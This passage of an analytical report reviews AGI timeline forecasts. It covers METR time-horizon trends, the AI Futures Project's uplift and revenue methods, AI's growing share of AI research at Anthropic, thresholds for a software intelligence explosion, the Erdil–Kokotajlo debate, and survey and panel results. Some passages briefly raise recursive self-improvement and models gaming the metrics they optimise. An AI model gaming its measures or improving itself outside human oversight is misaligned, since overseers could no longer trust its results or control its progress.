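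| Assumption | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
| Present horizon is really 2.3 times longer | 18 |
| Present horizon is really 2.3 times shorter | 27 |
| Doubling every 7 months, as in 2019–2025 | 43 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 17 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 29 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, starting from 6.75 hours | 30 |

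The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. The reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty and found that a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by that factor in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

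AI ability is hardest to measure on long tasks. The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them (METR 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that in February Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, but it used new and harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

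Errors in measuring today's horizon matter less than a change in the growth rate, and there are arguments for both faster and slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that growth will slow. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post attributes much of this growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase the compute for this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

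Other forecasters expect growth to speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, since the skills are much the same, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of task length had not been equally hard so far. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The easy stretch therefore makes progress in earlier years look faster than it was, but doesn't inflate the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

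### The AI Futures Model

An AI with a long time horizon may not be an automated coder, meaning one that a leading company would choose over all its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model tries to connect time horizons to automated coders. Like Cotra's model, it compares available effective compute with the amount required, in this case for an automated coder.

The original version estimated the requirement from time horizons alone. A forecaster chose the horizon that an automated coder would have, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and perhaps no finite horizon does. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no work with colleagues,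 while a year of an engineer's work includes working out what other people want and maintaining code they wrote.

Kokotajlo's choice of horizon shows how much this depends on judgement. He had required an 80% horizon of three years, but the AI Futures Project explained that he cut this to one year in April because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate this change alone brings the date forward by six months.

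In August the group added two other methods. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, on the theory that customers pay more for more capable AI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and has been rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow, with members' central estimates between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They then guess the leading company's annual revenue when it first has an automated coder. If that were twenty times its present revenue, the company would reach it in about 20 months at sixfold annual growth.

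Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability. A company can earn more without improving its models, by raising its margins or giving customers a larger share of its chips. The revenue at which an automated coder would appear is also about as uncertain as the time horizon. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results, and the group gives most weight to uplift.

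### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. The simplest version of the method assumes that this gain doubles every d months:

months to automated coder = d × log2((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, must therefore rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

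| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Target uplift | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |

The choice of target has little effect on the forecast. Using the full model's median of 32x adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date. That small effect is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where plausible targets range from months of work to no finite length.

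The present uplift makes much more difference, and the evidence about it conflicts. METR's experiments with programmers gave estimates from 1.04x to 1.2x. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their answers had a geometric mean of 4x. Both sets of estimates are probably biased, in opposite directions. METR thinks its estimates are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees were judging their own company's product, and they had to imagine how long their work would have taken without it. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise that also draws on other estimates, including a private one from Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research and development.

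These figures also date from different months, which matters because the gain doubles so fast. Nine months from Anthropic's April survey is January 2027, so the most optimistic version of the calculation can soon be tested. METR published the update to its uplift study in February 2026, and 33 months from then is November 2028.

More recent evidence suggests that METR's range is now too low, at least for some work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot had no group working without AI, but Fable 5's speed-up over such a group would be at least 1.8x on this task unless Opus 4.6 slowed people down.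 This was a single task with a measurable result, the kind of work where AI is most useful.

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys. In seven months, the average reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x, so the gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, accounted for part of the rise. Exaggeration by employees would make the estimated doubling time too short only if it grew over time, which could happen as enthusiasm for the tools spread. If employees always reported three times the true gain, the reported gain would still double as often as the true one. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

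With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be more confident. Because he chose all the inputs himself, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen them. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that supported their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation first.

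### Whether the measured tasks represent the rest

Time horizons cover tasks that a computer can check, and companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on others. The post *How to game the METR plot* raises a narrower version of this problem with METR's older tasks. Public descriptions of the tasks were available, and only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which OpenAI openly trained its models to do. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

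METR's November update included some work that requires more judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

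Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. His figures imply an 80% horizon for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation of METR's results, based on ECI scores, gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September. Comparing estimates for the same models narrowed the gap, but only to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

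Some of this gap is due to the extrapolation. Two months later, METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and an AI's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. It is harder to dismiss Naam's finding that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If horizon estimates are too high by a constant factor of 33, the forecast date moves back by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Slower growth on real work would delay it by much more.

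These results are stronger evidence against early AGI than against an early automated coder, because much of an engineer's work is checkable and companies are training their models heavily on it. But an automated coder must also choose sensible designs and notice when a request is a mistake, and the trend in time horizons provides little evidence about those abilities. Uplift is better evidence of them because it covers all the work engineers do.

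### How the group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published its members' median dates for AGI, so readers can follow how the members responded to the evidence. The April 2026 figures are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
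| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, the forecast dates moved later even though AI was improving faster than before. When Kokotajlo changed his median in August, he recommended the reasoning in Greenblatt's (2025) *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for a sudden jump that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. The jump did not come, although horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Lifland moved his date in July after correcting errors in the group's earlier model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and again in November because of early results from the new AI Futures Model.

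In April 2026 both forecasters instead moved their dates earlier. New models had kept to the fast trend, and METR's revised set of tasks showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The August update, which introduced uplift and revenue, made their dates only slightly earlier.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work. This milestone is harder than the automated coder. A company would have to prefer relying entirely on AI researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it an even chance of arriving before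 2029. The group's members also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of reaching that figure by November below 4%.

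To get new dates, the group kept the old model but used only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May moved the dates later. This method relies on unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction, for reasons the group could not establish. The group's simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on those runs, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from extending the uplift that employees report.

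The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3x to 3x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected about 1.3x for 2026. An acceleration that low would have given the group much less reason to change its dates.

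## Whether AI doing AI research brings the date forward

METR's estimate for Anthropic moved forecasts so much because of a feedback loop. AI does some of the research that improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI, which then does more of the research. Suppose AGI is six years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles and stays there, AGI arrives in three years. If the pace doubles now and then doubles again each year, AGI arrives in two. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the speed-up will last, grow or fade.

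### The threshold for a runaway loop

The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter by improving its own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. Tom Davidson and James Tillman think this would be faster than a feedback loop that has to wait for new factories (*Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, Forethought, 2026).

In such a loop, better AI gets more research done, but each further improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research and work faster in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much new work as the one before, and the AIs do that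 work 2^r times as fast. So each doubling takes 2/2^r times as long as the last.

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows one case of each, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of total research | Months, if r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Months, if r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
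|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.8x | 12 | 1.4x |
| Second | 8.5 | 8x | 17 | 2x |
| Third | 6 | 23x | 24 | 2.8x |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 64x | 34 | 4x |

With r at 1.5, software becomes 64 times as efficient in 31 months, and in theory it then doubles in efficiency infinitely many times in the next ten months. In reality, r must eventually fall, because algorithms can't improve forever. Nobody knows how much more they can improve. One estimate, which Tillman doubts, puts the ideal at a brain the size of a honeybee's that has learned for a million years. With r at 0.5, even a fourfold gain takes more than seven years.

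AI can still speed up progress if r is below 1. If AI suddenly did ten times as much research as people had, progress would jump, and companies would still be adding chips. But the jump would fade as discoveries got harder. The public can't easily tell whether r is below 1, because the data that would settle it is inside AI companies.

### What slows the loop

Researchers need chips as well as ideas, since they test most ideas by training models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple rule in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Research output is then the square root of the product of labour and compute, so with a fixed stock of chips, four times as much labour only doubles the output. In the model above, this raises the threshold for r from 1 to 2. With r at 1.5, progress now slows down, and each doubling takes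 19% longer than the last.

Some of that loss disappears if better algorithms also let researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips. But some breakthroughs only help in large models. Forethought's examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each input. A million automated researchers with very little computing power for experiments might test the next such idea, see no benefit and drop it.

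A new algorithm also has no effect on what AI can do until a company trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project's model left out this training time until its August 2026 revision. It now simulates the leading company's training run, so software improvements take effect only through training. The change made projected progress after the automated coder somewhat slower and very fast acceleration less likely. In the r = 1.5 example, three months of training after each doubling would lengthen the gaps to 15, 11.5, 9 and 7.2 months, and no gap could be shorter than three months. A company could cut the training time, but with the same chips it would then put less compute into each model.

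Other steps may also have to happen in order, however many AIs are available. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, suspected that it left out some of these steps, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and AGI. He also put an upper limit on that gap in most simulations, because the model doesn't count AI's help in designing and making chips.

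Research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run, could lag behind coding, in which case human researchers would still be choosing experiments long after AI can carry them out. The evidence is mixed. In unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. The August revision drew on these tests, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. But in METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as it does with a new research direction. Models could become very good at picking experiments that raise a given score while remaining poor at deciding which score matters.

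### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure is one of several in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, staff chat and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

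KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by this measure, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The obvious weakness is that Claude models rated Claude's contribution. The rise from under 1% may also look more sudden than it was. If AI's part in many similar tasks grew gradually from half to most of the work, those tasks would all have moved into the top group at about the same time.

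The share of code that AI writes is higher still, but it's a worse guide to the speed of research. 53AI's *当 AI 开始自我构建*, a translation of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted and that each engineer produced about eight times as much code as a few years earlier. Infobae reported in October 2026 that the share had passed 90% in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Nobody thinks research has sped up that much, and Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share makes engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

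The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, according to OpenAI data cited in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). These figures measure cost, not what the company got for the money.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it measured how fast the models themselves were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists its main limits. The acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. At 1.4x, six years of progress would take a little over four years instead of three. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Globaia's summary of the study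 adds that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR measures the recent doubling against a period that begins in March 2024, so the doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress, and METR thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025.

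### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra, who had no part in METR's study, calculates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She assumes that training runs keep growing at the old rate, so all the extra growth must come from software. If software used to supply half the growth in effective compute, it must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If it used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration. Because experiments also need chips, she squares this range to estimate the labour speed-up, which gives a factor of four to nine.

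Cotra raises this to about 10x for the present, because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x from the company's internal models. Cotra's 10x is demanding because it means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the reading, thinking and meetings, which is more than a team of ten would achieve.

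Anthropic's own measurements are hard to reconcile with a 10x speed-up. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no human time at all, researchers would still need 74% of their old hours for the rest, a speed-up of only 1.35x. To reach 10x, they would have to do the remaining work more than seven times as fast. Claude's share may have grown by October, and Claude collaborates on most of the remaining work, but a sevenfold gain on tasks that people still lead seems large.

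How much faster labour speeds up progress is also disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up labour about 5x would double overall progress, and gives about 8x as the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about 40x, roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If Anthropic was right, even 12x would fall well short of doubling progress, and something besides faster researchers would have to explain much of METR's result.

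Cotra's argument implies that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the pace at double, because discoveries keep getting harder and a company can't hire people much faster than before. AI's contribution may well keep growing. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

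### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop is strong enough. In 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu were starting a company to automate all work, he told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. He argued that even reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lacked abilities that animals have. In a debate for Epoch AI, his colleague Matthew Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 or more. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account, they differed mainly over agency, the ability to act effectively in pursuit of a goal. Erdil thought agency was much harder to achieve than the specialised skills AI had acquired. If he is right, fast progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence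 that AI will soon be able to do most jobs.

A strong enough feedback loop can solve even a hard problem quickly, so Erdil's late date also requires the loop to be weak. This was his main argument when he met Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil says that for a software-only explosion, AIs would have to keep finding ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data far more efficiently. The loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stopped, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this a high probability.

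He can accept METR's estimate and still hold this view. Anthropic's pace doubled while its supply of chips was growing and AI was taking over work that people used to do. Both changes would raise the pace for a while even if r were 0.5. We could conclude that r is above the threshold only if progress kept accelerating after those gains had run out, or with the supply of chips held fixed, and nobody has observed either.

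Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is closer to Kokotajlo. Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows the work, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, about fifteen years earlier than "three decades" implied in 2025, though AGI and full automation may not be quite the same event.

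If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's two numbers imply about a 20% chance of it in the next two years and about 30% in the twelve years from 2029 to 2040, or 10% a year followed by 2.5% a year. So although his median is late, he considers the next two years much more likely to bring full automation than any later two-year period.

### The reply to Erdil

Kokotajlo replied that AI research could be automated before AI has all the missing abilities. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Current AI needs far more data to learn than a person does, but automated researchers could work on that as they would on any other research problem. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly". If he is right, AI at first needs to be good only at AI research, and the agency problem Erdil raises would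 delay AGI only if that research requires agency.

Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research suits current models unusually well. He points out that researchers can automatically check many kinds of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on a narrow test also often help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images.

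He also has an answer to the worry about fixed data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI researchers do both without expertise in other fields, so AIs that can replace them could presumably do both too.

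Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game is most of the work. The models' failure in METR's test is relevant here because designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure. Patel's reply works best for goals that researchers already know how to score.

Neither reply establishes that the loop is above the threshold. Kokotajlo explains why a strong loop would remove AI's remaining weaknesses, and Patel explains why AI could do much of the research, but Erdil questions how much progress that research would yield with limited chips. METR's result makes a strong loop more likely than it seemed in 2025, but outsiders can hardly be confident either way while the most informative evidence is secret. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil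 expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

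## What surveys and forecasting panels say, and how they have scored

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree partly about evidence that AI companies keep secret. People who can't judge that dispute often turn to surveys, but the dates in surveys also vary widely. In early 2026, users of one forecasting website gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, while a panel of experts gave answers that imply a date in the late 2050s. Many of these groups have also forecast test scores, revenue and other things that people can already check.

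### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, and also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about near-term politics and economics.

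The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a system that outperformed nine in ten programmers, lawyers and analysts, but not nine in ten diplomats, would not count.

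Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens and, if so, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years ignore the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 puts that chance back in.

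| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median at 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading gives the median as 2050 without mentioning the condition, so quoting it makes the experts sound seven or eight years more optimistic than they were.

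The overall figures are approximate because they multiply two medians, and the median panellist on one question may not be the median panellist on the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Their overall chances, however, are 25%, 72% and 10%, so the true median is 25%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panellists most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest. That pattern is plausible, so 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate.

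The panellists were also predicting their own group's opinion, which may lag behind the event. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question that depended even more on the group's opinion. It asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid", and the organisers at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who thought rapid progress 60% likely, and expected nearly all panellists to agree on what had happened, could reasonably have answered "almost all of them". The organisers corrected their wording but said their main findings still held. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability, but a divided panel could still delay the date.

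An overall chance of 20% by 2039 is well above what history alone suggests. Davidson's method gave about 4% to 8% by 2040 for the middle of his range. To get from there to 20%, someone must think that what we know about AI multiplies the odds by about three to six.

In the same round, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, higher than the median of 20% for AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the gap may be because many panellists think AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI. They may also not have checked their two answers for consistency.

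### The same survey, 69 years apart

Researchers' answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

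An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date therefore shouldn't be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, earlier surveys found the same pattern. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves, but random groups of researchers shouldn't differ by that much.

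80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do them better, though the question was only about what machines could do. It also suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully. Asking about occupations may bring to mind particular jobs that seem hard to automate, while "every task" stays abstract.

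The survey contains another inconsistency. Respondents gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but their median answer for an AI that could do the job of an AI researcher, the job they knew best, was 5% by 2033. The second chance should have been at least as high as the first, because an AI researcher's tasks are only a small part of "every task".

The combined date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a complete curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people give a 10%, 20% and 90% chance by 2040, the average is 40% but the median is 20%.

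The survey is useful evidence that in 2023 many AI researchers took seriously the possibility of AGI within a couple of decades. Its estimate of 2047 deserves much less weight, because the estimate for a logically easier question was 2116.

### Forecasting sites and company leaders

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and later scores them. According to 80,000 Hours, in February 2026 its users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The question had received nearly 2,000 forecasts over the years. The question's definition of AGI has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic ability, so an AI could do all office work and still not qualify. None of the conditions tests whether a system can manage long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI might meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

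People who choose to answer a Metaculus question about AGI are probably unusually interested in AI, and this kind of selection seems to affect forecasts a lot. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, using the same definition. A year later Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Part of that gap came from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts. The rest could be because studying AI leads people to expect AGI sooner, or because people who already expect it soon are more likely to study AI.

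| Group | When asked | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 |
| LEAP experts, overall | April–May 2026 | About 2042 | About 2057 |
| AI researchers, all tasks | 2023 | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| AI researchers, all occupations | 2023 | After 2079 | 2116 |

Company leaders expect AGI sooner than almost anyone. In January 2025 they typically predicted that it would arrive in two to five years. That April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By September 2026 OpenAI's president was saying that his company had reached it. These leaders see new models before outsiders do, but they also use such predictions to raise money, and they rarely define AGI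 precisely enough for anyone to score their predictions.

Some of company leaders' more specific predictions have already failed. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions, only one of them as correct: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for being prominent are too few to estimate how reliable company leaders are, and a failed prediction may be nearly right. At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI passed 90% in September 2026, nine months after the ledger's deadline.

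Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that things company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same held for AGI, a rough correction for this optimism would turn "two to five years" from January 2025 into two to 15 years, or 2027 to 2040. But Todd's finding comes from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether company leaders' longer forecasts are wrong by the same factor.

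### How forecasts of the past two years turned out

Todd checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

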